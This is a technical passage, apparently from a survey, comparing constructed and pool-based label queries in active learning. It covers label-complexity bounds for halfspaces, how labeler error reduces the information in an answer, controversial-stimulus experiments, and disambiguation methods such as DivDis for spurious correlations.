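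The factors d and 1/p multiply because random points in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. For two random Gaussian points in 100 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.1. Suppose a pool learner has used about 1/p labels to find its first rare-class example. That example lies beyond the boundary, but most of its length is in directions unrelated to w. No other point in the pool is close to it, so it gives little indication of where the next rare-class example is, and finding that one takes nearly another 1/p labels. The irrelevant parts average out only after the learner has found about d examples, when their mean points roughly along w. A larger pool contains some points that happen to lie nearer to the examples already found, which accounts for the factor log m.

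This argument is hard to make rigorous because the common-class answers also carry some information. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a counting argument instead. They first show that a learner with an error of p/2 could use its hypothesis to find d rare-class examples with only about d more labels, so learning cannot take many fewer labels than finding those examples. Next, they treat a querying strategy as a decision tree. Among the paths with r queries, at most (er/k)ᵏ find exactly k rare-class examples. If the boundary has a random orientation, the k examples on any one path all belong to the rare class with a probability of roughly pᵏ. The product of this count and this probability is tiny unless r is at least about k/p, and the argument works for k up to about d/log m.

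With d = 100 and an error of 0.01, ignoring all constants and logarithms, the pool learner needs 100/0.01 = 10,000 labels and the learner that constructs queries needs 100 + 100 = 200. The ignored factors matter at this size. For a pool of a million points, log m is about 14, and dividing by that alone would cut 10,000 to about 700. The figures are therefore a better guide to how the label counts grow than to how many labels a particular project would need. Doubling d and halving the error quadruples the number of labels for the pool learner but only doubles it for the other.

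Constructing queries helps because the learner no longer depends on which inputs are in the pool. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues first estimates p with random queries and finds a rough direction for the boundary. In each later round, it draws about d queries from a Gaussian flattened around its current estimate of the boundary, where both classes are common. It uses the answers to reduce the error in the direction by a constant factor.

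With perfect answers, a learner could avoid even the 1/p term by asking about points very far from the origin, almost half of which fall in the rare class. This is the triangle trick again, and it is fragile. Real Gaussian samples practically never lie that far out, so someone could answer every such query wrongly and still have a negligible error rate on real data. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that with even a tiny amount of such noise, it again takes nearly 1/p queries to find the first rare-class example. A safer shortcut is to use existing records. If a developer already has a few random examples of the rare class, the 1/p term disappears and about d constructed queries are enough.

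### When a large enough pool closes the gap

Rare but real inputs can sometimes replace constructed ones. Dasgupta places his circle at height 1 in three-dimensional space, considers only boundaries through the origin, and mixes in a small fraction τ of points from a second circle at height 0. A boundary that cuts a tiny arc off the upper circle still divides the lower circle in half. The learner can therefore run a binary search on the lower circle, use the result to pick one positive and one negative point on the upper circle, and finish with another binary search. This reduces the number of labels from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), but the learner has to inspect at least about 1/τ unlabeled points to find any from the lower circle. For example, if τ is one in a million, saving several hundred labels requires inspecting millions of unlabeled points.

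Dasgupta's splitting index describes the trade-off between labels and unlabeled examples. It is defined over pairs of surviving hypotheses that disagree on more than a fraction ε of the inputs. A good query eliminates one or both hypotheses in at least a fraction ρ of these pairs, whichever answer comes back. If good queries make up a fraction τ of the data, the number of labels needed grows with 1/ρ and the number of unlabeled examples with 1/τ.

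Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, identifies distributions for which an unlimited pool always makes up for the missing constructed queries. For homogeneous halfspaces, only an input's direction from the origin matters, and there are two conditions:

- No hyperplane through the origin has positive probability.
- Every patch of directions, however small, has positive probability when taken together with the patch opposite it.

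An opposite direction is as good as the direction itself because a homogeneous halfspace gives the two opposite labels. If both conditions hold, a pool learner needs on the order of

d log³d · log(d/(εδ))

labels, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The best known algorithm with constructed queries saves only one factor of log d. The bound is the same for every distribution that meets the conditions, whatever its shape. It also covers off-center halfspaces if the data can fall anywhere in space and no hyperplane has positive probability, which includes Gaussian data.

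This is compatible with the lower bound for Gaussian data, because that bound has log m in its denominator. For the pool learner to need only about d log(1/ε) labels, log m has to be around 1/ε. At an error of 0.01, the pool would have to contain roughly e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, points.

Sharma's learner simulates an algorithm that constructs queries. It first uses unlabeled data to find a margin so narrow that real inputs rarely fall within it, wherever the boundary lies. Whenever the simulated algorithm queries a constructed point, the learner waits for a real input in almost the same or almost the opposite direction and queries that instead. This substitution can give a wrong label only if the constructed point was very close to the boundary, and Sharma modifies the algorithm to tolerate wrong labels there.

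Both conditions are necessary for a general guarantee. Sharma shows that the second is necessary by placing m clusters of points along a curve in three dimensions. One hypothesis labels every cluster positive, and each of m others labels a different single cluster negative. With 1,000 clusters, a pool learner needs at least 500 labels even with unlimited unlabeled data, because the data never include the directions between and around the clusters. A learner that constructs queries needs 11 labels. Its first query, away from the data, shows whether any cluster is negative, and the other ten find which one by binary search.

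The counterexample for the first condition puts half of the data exactly on a hyperplane in four dimensions and scatters the rest around it. The candidate boundaries are this hyperplane and slightly tilted versions of it. Each tilted candidate labels a different one of the points on the hyperplane negative. If the tilt is small enough, all the candidates agree on every scattered point the learner has seen, so these points cannot replace constructed ones, however close they are. A constructed query can lie on the hyperplane where there is no data, and binary search then works as before.

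Even when both conditions hold, no pool size is large enough for every distribution. For any budget U of unlabeled examples, Sharma builds a smooth, symmetric distribution in which the informative directions have a total probability of only 1/(100U). A learner that inspects U examples has a 99% chance of seeing none of these directions, and it needs at least 1/(10ε) labels, which is 100 for ε = 0.001. Because the distribution depends on U, this does not mean that a single distribution makes every finite pool too small. The simulation is also impractical for data spread evenly over a sphere, where it needs a number of unlabeled examples that grows exponentially with d, while existing methods need about d/ε.

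For less contrived data, a pool size fixed in advance can be enough. When the boundary passes through the mean of the data, Sharma shows this for all log-concave densities, which include Gaussians, and for some densities with heavier tails. For even heavier tails, the worst-case number of labels grows as ε^(−(d−2)/d). At ε = 0.001, this factor is 10 in three dimensions and about 870 in 100 dimensions, close to the 1,000 in the circle example.

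Another of Sharma's theorems covers the case where queries come from one distribution and error is measured under another. The same label bound holds if the query distribution covers all directions and the error distribution puts no probability on any hyperplane. The queries therefore don't have to match the deployment distribution, but they must at least occasionally include the directions that distinguish the hypotheses.

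### Narrowing the hypotheses

A learner restricted to real points can also need few labels if the set of hypotheses is narrow. The circle example requires a different boundary direction for each arc. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, assume that the boundary has one of D known directions and make no assumption about how the data are arranged. Their algorithm needs on the order of D + log n queries to learn the labels of all n points in a pool, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

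Running a separate binary search over n points for each of D directions takes about D log n labels. Black and colleagues run the searches together. Each batch of a constant number of queries either rules out one direction or shrinks the set of unresolved points by a constant factor for all directions at once. For 100 directions and 10,000 points, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of labels from about 1,300 to about 110.

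One special case is the decision stump, a rule that compares one feature with a threshold. If the label depends on one of d features, and both that feature and the threshold are unknown, a learner needs only about d + log n labels, all on real points. But Black and colleagues note that with decision trees of depth two, which check a second feature after the first, a learner may again have to label every point, because two thresholds are enough to isolate a single point from all the others.

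### Small changes to real inputs

A learner can also edit a real input slightly, which gives it more freedom than selecting a real input but less than constructing one from scratch. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) formalizes this for inputs made of n yes-or-no attributes. A query is r-local if it differs from some training example in at most r attributes. The learner can ask only about its training examples when r = 0, and about any input when r = n. In the paper's example of medical records, a doctor might see an unrestricted query as gibberish but could probably make sense of a real record with a few changed entries.

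Queries that change a single attribute can be enough to learn a rule. Suppose the label depends on whether an odd number of attributes in some unknown subset are present. The learner takes one labeled record and requests labels for copies that each have one attribute flipped. The label changes exactly when the flipped attribute belongs to the subset, so with 100 attributes, the labels of one record and 100 edited copies determine the rule. Here the queries mostly save computation. Without label errors, about as many random examples would be enough, because the learner could solve a system of linear equations. But when some labels are randomly wrong, learning this rule from random examples alone is notoriously hard, and Awasthi and colleagues observe that 1-local queries make it possible in polynomial time.

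Their main results also concern running time. They show that queries changing on the order of log n attributes are enough to learn several richer classes efficiently. These include polynomial-size decision trees, provided the attributes are independent and none is almost always present or almost always absent. The proof for one of the classes, polynomials with few terms, covers any "locally smooth" distribution, in which changing one attribute changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor α. If α = 2, ten changes make an input at most 1,024 times rarer, so the edited input remains somewhat natural as measured by its probability.

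Under standard cryptographic assumptions, local queries that allow r + 1 changes are strictly more powerful than those that allow r. Awasthi and colleagues also prove that allowing a constant number of changes does not help under the uniform distribution if no hypothesis in the class fits the labels perfectly.

A slightly edited example may not be recognizable either. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) presents staying close to real examples as a way to avoid inputs that nobody can classify, but changing one field of a medical record can produce a male patient who is listed as pregnant. How well the approach works also depends on what the attributes are. A cow on sand is one change away from a cow on grass if the attributes are "animal" and "background", but many thousands of changes away if they are pixels, and editing a few pixels leaves the cow on grass.

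### What carries over to neural networks

The results on halfspaces apply most directly when a developer keeps a network's learned features fixed and trains only a final linear layer. The dimension d is then the number of features. Sharma uses this setting for verifiers, which are models that judge whether a step in a chain of reasoning is valid. A generator easily produces unlabeled steps, but labeling them requires expert judgment. In one family of 2ᵐ possible verifiers, a learner that chooses which steps to label needs m labels, but it must choose from a pool of at least about 2ᵐ steps. For m = 10, it needs ten labels and roughly a thousand unlabeled steps, while learning from successful demonstrations alone takes about a thousand demonstrations.

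Real features may well violate Sharma's conditions. Many networks compute their features with ReLU units, which output either zero or a positive number. Exact zeros put positive probability on a hyperplane, which breaks the first condition. Because no feature is negative, the data and their reflections also leave most directions empty, which breaks the second. Sharma notes that many distributions without these properties are still easy to learn from, so the violation removes the guarantee but does not prove that the restriction requires many more labels. Constructed queries also have a problem here, since a point in feature space may not correspond to any image a person could look at.

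When the whole network is trainable, the hypotheses are far more flexible, and even a learner that can construct any query may need many labels. Wang and Dughmi show this with intervals. If a rule is positive only inside one short, unknown interval, a query anywhere else returns "negative" and reveals almost nothing about where the interval is, so the learner needs about 1/ε queries. They also describe a class of continuous functions with just four linear pieces, which a small ReLU network can produce. Two well-placed labels would confirm any labeling in this class, but a learner that does not know where to place them needs a number of queries that grows as a power of 1/ε. For networks, then, the restriction could add few labels in the worst case simply because a learner without it also needs many.

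The worst case also poorly describes a system with a short list of rival hypotheses, such as the output heads of Lee and colleagues. Black and colleagues use disambiguation queries for such lists. If the pool can separate the candidates, each answer eliminates at least one, so finding the intended hypothesis among k candidates takes at most k − 1 labels. An ideal constructed query would halve the list each time. With ten candidates, the restricted search therefore needs at most nine labels, where four might have been enough with constructed queries.

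Some of these bounds survive wrong answers. Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Revisiting Perceptron*, let each label be wrong with a probability of at most η. For homogeneous halfspaces and evenly spread data, their pool learner needs about

d / (1 − 2η)² · log(1/ε)

labels, which is about 1.6 times the error-free number at η = 0.1 and 25 times at η = 0.4. Sharma's simulation also tolerates random errors, by taking majority votes, but has no guarantee against errors that concentrate on the rare inputs it relies on. Black and colleagues allow a small fraction of the pool's labels to be wrong in any pattern, at the cost of an extra factor of log D. Wang and Dughmi leave errors to future work.

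The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues tolerates wrong answers to constructed queries, but the error rate it tolerates is defined on Gaussian data. A person who misjudged only very strange inputs would have an error rate close to zero. None of these comparisons assumes that people make more mistakes on constructed inputs than on real ones, so they probably overstate what a learner gives up by using real inputs.

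## Informative queries and labeler error

The input that would best separate the hypotheses under perfect answers may be a poor query if people label strange inputs less accurately than real ones. We can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much accuracy a strange query can lose before a real one becomes the better choice.

### The information in one answer

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and predict opposite answers to a query. The labeler error, e, is the probability that the person's answer differs from what the intended hypothesis says. The expected information in the answer, in bits, is

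1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

When two equally likely hypotheses predict different answers to a query, an answer that is always right gives 1 bit of information, which is enough to decide between them, and a random answer gives none. An answer with a 5% chance of error gives 0.71 bits and raises the probability of the hypothesis it supports from 50% to 95%. With a 40% chance of error, it gives 0.03 bits and raises that probability only to 60%.

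Many queries divide the hypotheses unevenly. If the hypotheses that predict "cow" have a total probability of q, the expected information is

H(q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e) − H(e)

The first term is the uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the person's mistakes, which gives no information about the hypotheses. Suppose ten equally likely hypotheses remain, and a real photo of a cow in the snow separates one from the other nine. A constructed picture that combines several unusual backgrounds might split the ten evenly.

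| Labeler error | Even split (5 against 5) | Uneven split (1 against 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If people mislabel the snow photo 5% of the time, it yields 0.30 bits, and the constructed picture yields more only if people mislabel it less than about 19% of the time. A strange query can therefore be more informative than a natural one even if people mislabel it several times as often, but not if they can barely interpret it. At 40% error, the constructed picture yields a tenth as much information as the snow photo.

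The calculation assumes that the algorithm uses the correct value of e when it updates its probabilities. An algorithm that instead eliminates every hypothesis that contradicts an answer will discard the intended one with probability e at each query on which the hypotheses differ. At 5% error, ten such queries will eliminate the intended hypothesis 40% of the time. Underestimating the error is also harmful. If the algorithm assumes 5% and the true figure is 40%, then 40% of the time the probability it assigns to the intended hypothesis drops from 50% to 5%. On average, the log-probability of the intended hypothesis falls by 0.77 bits per answer, so the algorithm would have done better not to ask.

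Asking more people helps if they err independently. If each person errs 40% of the time, a majority vote of about 65 people is as reliable as one person who errs 5% of the time. But if something about the picture misleads everyone in the same way, the majority will be wrong too. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, study a similar difficulty, in which a query that gets a wrong answer gets the same wrong answer every time. Repeating the query is then useless, and an algorithm can catch the mistake only by comparing answers to related queries.

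### Why "cannot tell" is better than a guess

A person who cannot recognize an input can admit it or guess. Suppose someone recognizes 60% of the queries and labels those perfectly. If the form offers a "cannot tell" option, each query yields 0.6 bits of information on average, because 60% of the answers settle the question and the rest change nothing. If the form requires a label and the person flips a coin on the other 40%, the overall error is 20% and the yield falls to 0.28 bits. The person knows the same amount in both cases, but the yield is lower in the second because the guesses can't be distinguished from the informed labels.

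The relative benefit of letting labelers abstain grows as the queries get stranger. A labeler who recognizes only 20% of them provides 0.2 bits per query when allowed to abstain and 0.03 bits when forced to guess.

If people abstain too readily, the algorithm loses useful information. A person with a vague impression that is right 70% of the time could still contribute 0.12 bits. A confidence scale keeps this information, since the algorithm can give a label marked "guessing" less weight than one marked "certain". This works only if people's stated confidence tracks their accuracy, which the developer can check on inputs with known labels.

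Angluin and colleagues formally compare abstentions with wrong labels. In one model, the person may reply "I don't know" on a limited set of inputs, which an adversary picks to be as unhelpful as possible. In the other, the person gives wrong labels on such a set. The algorithm can also propose a complete hypothesis and receive either a confirmation or a correctly labeled counterexample. An algorithm that can learn a class of hypotheses efficiently despite wrong labels can also do so despite abstentions, by replacing every "I don't know" with an arbitrary label. The paper leaves the converse open, but it describes a class for which wrong labels require more queries than abstentions do, by more than any polynomial factor.

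### Three causes of bad answers

A labeler may make an error because they can't make out what the input shows, as with the blurred wildlife photos in the study by Beery and colleagues. The question has a correct answer, but the input doesn't convey it, so a sharper image or more context can help. Restricting queries to natural inputs addresses this cause of error better than it addresses other causes, but only partly.

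In other cases the input is clear but the judgment is hard. Two species of gull may differ only in the shade of their legs, or two robot movements may be almost equally good. More time, an expert or several opinions will reduce the error. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) describes a method that gives the most accurate labelers the examples the classifier is least certain about and gives the other labelers the easier ones.

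Restricting queries to real data does little to prevent hard judgments, because an algorithm that selects informative queries also tends to select difficult ones. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) examines this problem in uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the examples closest to the classifier's current boundary. If people err most on such examples, the algorithm may collect a larger share of wrong labels than random selection would. The paper separates this effect from the possibility that wrong labels near the boundary do more damage than the same number scattered at random.

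Sometimes the person sees everything clearly and still has no answer, because their intention does not cover the case. Someone who wants a program to find cows may never have considered whether a plastic cow counts. The trolley problem is a more serious example. In such cases e is not well defined, because the intended hypothesis makes no prediction to compare with the person's answer. If the person is forced to choose, the resulting label looks like any other, and averaging the choices of a hundred people makes the label look even more trustworthy.

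Angluin and colleagues let the final hypothesis give any label to inputs that a person cannot classify. They reason that if nobody can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it does not matter what the system calls it. This is sensible for a blur that the algorithm generated, but less so for a case that the system will encounter in use, where someone has to decide what it should do, or for a photo that has a correct label but is too unclear for the person to read.

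All three causes produce inconsistent labels, so a developer cannot tell them apart from the labels alone. The simplest remedy is to offer labelers a separate reply for each, such as "I can't make this out", "too close to call" and "it depends what you want". Repeating some queries also helps. If each person gives the same confident answer twice but different people disagree, they probably have different rules in mind. If the same person's answers change, it is more likely that the input is illegible or the judgment is hard.

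### Blurred digits and controversial images

The best-known failure of constructed queries came from an algorithm that had worked very well without human labelers. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, trained small neural networks by searching for the boundaries between classes. The algorithm draws a line between a positive and a negative example, queries the halfway point, and continues with a binary search to find where the boundary crosses the line. For inputs with n numbers, it needs n crossing points to determine one flat piece of the boundary. On some simulated problems it reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while ordinary training was still stuck after 150 hours. Labels in these tests came from a known function, so every query was labeled correctly.

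In 1992, Lang and Baum tried the approach on handwritten digits with people as labelers. According to Angluin and colleagues, a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. The search procedure makes such inconsistency almost inevitable, because after five answers the remaining interval is a thirty-second of its original length, and the labeler must then distinguish blends that differ by about 3%. Angluin and colleagues also say that people are generally inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. The labelers therefore faced both illegible images and hard judgments, so the attempt might have failed even with realistic images of digits halfway between a 5 and a 7.

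Later experiments constructed images that are far from any boundary according to the models. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, tested which of several neural networks classifies images most like a person. Starting from random noise, they adjusted an image until one network classified it with high confidence as a 7 and not a 3, while another did the reverse with high confidence. Such an image is a disambiguation query for two hypotheses. Thirty people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits.

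Seven of the nine networks had correlations with people's ratings between 0.89 and 0.92 on the ordinary digits, but between 0.43 and 0.57 on the constructed images. A network that models how each digit is drawn had the highest correlation on the constructed images, 0.67, but the second lowest on the ordinary digits, 0.78. The two sets of queries favored different hypotheses, and which result matters depends on the purpose. Behavior on strange images is important evidence for a theory of human vision, while the ordinary digits are closer to the inputs that a machine for reading postcodes would receive.

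People saw nothing meaningful in many of the constructed images, especially when both networks had learned only to map images to labels. If a person sees neither a 3 nor a 7, the answer is evidence against both networks as models of human vision but does not help choose between them. In a second experiment, with small color pictures and 60 people, some pilot participants rated every unnatural image as containing no object. The researchers then told participants that every image would contain hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognize. These changes made the ratings more varied but also discouraged people from reporting that they saw nothing.

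### Strange sentences

Constructed queries worked better with text. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) compared nine language models, the strongest of which was GPT-2, from 2019. They showed 100 people pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence they would be more likely to come across. A model's prediction was correct if it gave the higher probability to the sentence the person chose.

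Random pairs of real sentences revealed no significant differences between the models. The researchers then searched a large collection of real sentences for pairs that two models ranked in opposite orders. These pairs revealed many differences, and six of the nine models predicted people's choices significantly less well than other people's choices did. The researchers also constructed pairs by replacing words in a real sentence so that one model assigned it a lower probability while another did not. These pairs separated the models further, and the weakest models' accuracy fell far below chance. Choosing real sentences carefully had already provided much of the benefit.

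Participants also agreed more often on the strange, constructed pairs than on the selected real ones. At least nine of ten made the same choice on 60.0% of the constructed pairs, compared with 52.2% of the random real pairs and 36.6% of the selected real pairs. One selected pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". All ten participants preferred the first, but people write both kinds of sentence, and many such choices rest on a weak impression. In a constructed pair, one sentence is often clearly garbled, as in "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope".

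This is good evidence that natural queries are not always easier, but the task favored strange sentences because participants had to judge how likely a sentence was, and strangeness was itself a clue. If they had been asked whether a film review was positive, a garbled sentence might have been much harder to judge than a real one. The researchers also warn that when both sentences are unacceptable in different ways, people may weigh one defect against another inconsistently.

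### Studies from 2026

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, again searched for images that two classifiers label differently, but only among the outputs of a generator trained on photographs, so the images stayed closer to real ones. The four classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network's labels stable under tiny deliberate changes to an image. In the 2020 experiments, unrestricted searches against pairs of such classifiers had often produced unrecognizable images.

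Sixty people labeled the resulting 1,008 images, ten per image. They chose between two categories, such as lion and garbage truck, and marked each answer "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". An individual's choice matched the majority of the other nine 85% to 87% of the time, and about 93% of the time when the individual was certain. If the majority's choice is the intended label, the labeler error is 13% to 15%, and a query that splits the hypotheses evenly yields about 0.4 bits, more than the 0.30 bits from the uneven but natural query in the earlier example. For answers marked "certain", the yield is about 0.63 bits.

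The form had no option for "neither", so people may have agreed on which category fitted less badly without seeing a convincing example of either. Reznik and colleagues write that some of the shapes are easy to recognize and others are ambiguous. They also did not show participants unrestricted images made for the same classifiers, so the study cannot show how much of the agreement was due to the generator.

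Each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time on the images made to target it, even when all ten people agreed, so people's consistent answers favored neither classifier overall. The images could have identified a human-like classifier if there had been one. When simulated choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 85% to 88%. As Benoit and colleagues argue theoretically, queries cannot select an intended hypothesis that is missing from the candidates.

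Classifiers that the search had not targeted did better, agreeing with people on 65% to 72% of the images. Some of the weaknesses the search finds are therefore specific to the two classifiers it is given. This is a reason for caution in disambiguation, because such weaknesses may never affect a real photo.

Varied inputs can sometimes replace a deliberate search for inputs on which models disagree. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) had 864 people arrange pairs of faces by how different they looked, and compared the results with six neural networks. With random pairs of computer-modeled faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted people's judgments. Pairs optimized to make the networks disagree revealed differences. But with photorealistic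 generated faces in varied poses, lighting and backgrounds, one network predicted the judgments better than the other five even on random pairs.

That network had learned to identify people from real photographs. On the computer-modeled faces, a network trained to infer the shape, texture and lighting behind an image was among the best instead. Guo and colleagues conclude that results from one kind of face may not carry over to another. A developer who queries only one type of input, natural or not, could therefore settle on a hypothesis that fits best only on that type.

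### Scores that favor easy questions

An acquisition score can account for how well a person can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate. The robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second as equally likely to be the one the user wants. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second would divide the possibilities in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

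Asking a user to choose between 2.5 and 7.5 meters per second divides the possibilities at the same point as asking about 4.9 and 5.1, because in both cases a user who wants less than 5 should choose the lower speed. Suppose that the reward drops by one unit for every meter per second away from the user's ideal, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A user whose ideal is 2 would then give the wrong answer 45% of the time for 4.9 and 5.1, but less than 1% of the time for 2.5 and 7.5.

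Volume removal, a common score at the time, is highest for queries where every answer is expected to remove a large share of the probability from the candidate reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the user two identical movements achieves the highest possible score. The user is equally likely to choose either one under every reward function, and the score does not distinguish this indecision from uncertainty about the reward. The method had worked in practice only because the optimization usually stopped at another query before finding this one.

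Their alternative is the expected information gain:

H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer given ω)

where ω stands for a candidate reward function. The first term is high when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the user would be unsure even with their preferences fixed, and the score subtracts it. This is the formula from the start of the section, with an error that depends on the query. Two identical movements now score zero, the lowest possible value.

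In simulations of four tasks, the new information-gain score led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers than volume removal. The researchers also tested 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm, asking each person 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and they preferred the behavior the robot learned from them in the two tasks where they compared the final behavior. The samples were small, but the results support the idea that easy questions can also be more informative.

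The paper also adds an "about equal" reply. With the setting used in the experiments, a user chooses it 46% of the time when two movements are equally good, and less than 2% of the time when their rewards differ by five units. Unlike "cannot tell", this reply is evidence about the reward, since it suggests the two movements have similar rewards. Adding it reduced the number of wrong answers under both scores.

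The model of the user determines which questions count as easy. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward, so a choice between two incomprehensible movements would count as easy if their predicted rewards were very different. The score handles hard judgments well, but it doesn't account for illegible inputs unless the model of the user includes them. Bıyık and colleagues let the developer subtract a further penalty for each query, and in one experiment they used it to favor pairs of movements that differ mainly in one respect. Reddy and colleagues instead use a realism term that penalizes improbable behavior. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) builds a preference for reliable answers into its model of the user's responses.

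A more direct approach is to measure the error. A developer can show a small sample of each type of query to two people and count how often they agree. If both err independently at the same rate e on yes-or-no questions, they agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

Agreement on 82% of queries then implies an error rate of 10%, and agreement on 52% implies 40%. These estimates can replace the assumed error rate in the information formula. They will be too low if people share a misperception, and agreement near 50% may also mean that the two people want different things.

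## Selecting queries from real unlabeled data

The simplest way to keep queries natural is to choose them from a pool of real inputs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Assemble a pool of unlabeled inputs that resembles deployment.
2. Train several hypotheses that fit the existing labels but disagree on the pool.
3. Score each input in the pool by how useful its label would be.
4. Remove near-duplicates from the highest-scoring inputs.
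5. Have people label the inputs that remain.
6. Use the labels to choose or retrain the hypotheses, then return to step 2 if the budget allows.

### Assembling the pool

The main choice in the first step is the source of the inputs. Unlabeled examples left over from the training source are easy to get, but they usually share the correlation that made the task ambiguous. Records from deployment are better, although privacy rules may prevent people from labeling them. Inputs from the web are plentiful but include many that the system will never encounter.

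Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a thin drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier can therefore do well by detecting the drain, but it then misses untreated patients. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues balanced the pool themselves so that half of the X-rays showed a drain. For patients without a drain, the chance that the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737. This gain is small, and a developer who can balance a pool in this way already knows about the drain.

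One sign of a bad pool is that the hypotheses agree on nearly all of it but often disagree on a fresh sample from deployment. If no input in the pool distinguishes between the hypotheses, later steps cannot fix this, and the developer has to find more real inputs, perhaps by searching for ones that resemble a generated example.

### Training hypotheses that disagree

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate". Its output heads share the whole network except for the last layer. Training minimizes the sum

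Σ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the i-th head, the middle sum runs over pairs of heads, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. L_fit is the head's error on the labeled training set. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the pool:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

Here p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) is how often each combination of predictions occurs in the pool, and p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) is how often it would occur if the heads' predictions were independent. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much these two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal.

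Suppose each of two heads labels half of the pool "cow". The mutual information between their predictions is 1 bit whether they agree on every photo or disagree on every photo, because in both cases one head's prediction determines the other's. It falls to zero when the heads agree on half of the "cow" photos and half of the "camel" photos. A head therefore can't lower the loss by simply reversing another head's answers.

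A head that labels every photo in the pool as a cow also has zero mutual information with any other head. L_reg prevents this by penalizing a head whose overall label proportions differ from those the developer expects.

In a simple two-dimensional test, both heads first learned the same rule and then diverged. After training, DivDis ranks the unlabeled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, requests labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. The standard setting is two heads and 16 labels.

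On the fully correlated version of Waterbirds, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group of photos, while ordinary training of a single network reached 7.0%. With four labels from the target data, DivDis also beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128. One added the labeled photos to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. In a task that paired pictures of digits with pictures of vehicles, a single label was enough to pick the better head.

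Choosing the queries well accounts for only part of this saving. DivDis needed far fewer labels than the fine-tuning methods even when the photos to label were chosen at random, because it only had to choose between two heads. It also had the advantage of using the unlabeled target photos, which neither fine-tuning method did.

The pool also suited the method unusually well because half of its photos had mismatched backgrounds. This made the bird rule and the background rule independent on the pool, which is what L_MI rewards. If only 0.05% of photos were mismatched and the two labels were equally common, the mutual information between the rules would be 0.99 bits, almost the maximum, so DivDis has the same trouble with rare mismatches as the similar methods described earlier.

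Developers also choose the number of heads. Lee and colleagues tested collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. Using four heads instead of two raised the best head's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.1% for a rule based on the second-easiest image, but only from 51.5% to 53.4% for one based on the hardest. Guessing gives 50%, so if the intended rule had used the hardest image, no head would have been worth selecting. A developer would notice this from the labels, because even the best head would get many of them wrong.

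### Scoring with a single model

Training rival hypotheses is not always necessary. Tamkin and colleagues used one network and requested labels for the inputs on which it was least confident, with the score

a(x) = −max p(y | x)

where the maximum is over the possible labels y. A network that represents both bird and background can be unsure about a waterbird on land because the two features point to different labels. Its own uncertainty then does the work of two disagreeing hypotheses.

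The benefit over random queries varied widely:

| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam | Species in wildlife camera photos | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | Whether a person is present | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon | Star rating of a written review | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The last column compares the number of labels each approach needed to reach the final accuracy achieved with random queries. On Waterbirds, accuracy on photos with mismatched backgrounds rose by 25 points, which accounts for most of the overall gain. Waterbirds is the only artificial dataset, so the smaller gains on the other datasets are probably a better guide to ordinary data.

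Tamkin and colleagues found a possible reason why only pretrained networks benefited. A linear classifier could separate the four combinations of bird and background far better using features from pretrained networks than from networks without pretraining. The pretraining data also mattered, since two networks pretrained on a larger image collection beat random on iWildCam, but one pretrained on a smaller collection did not.

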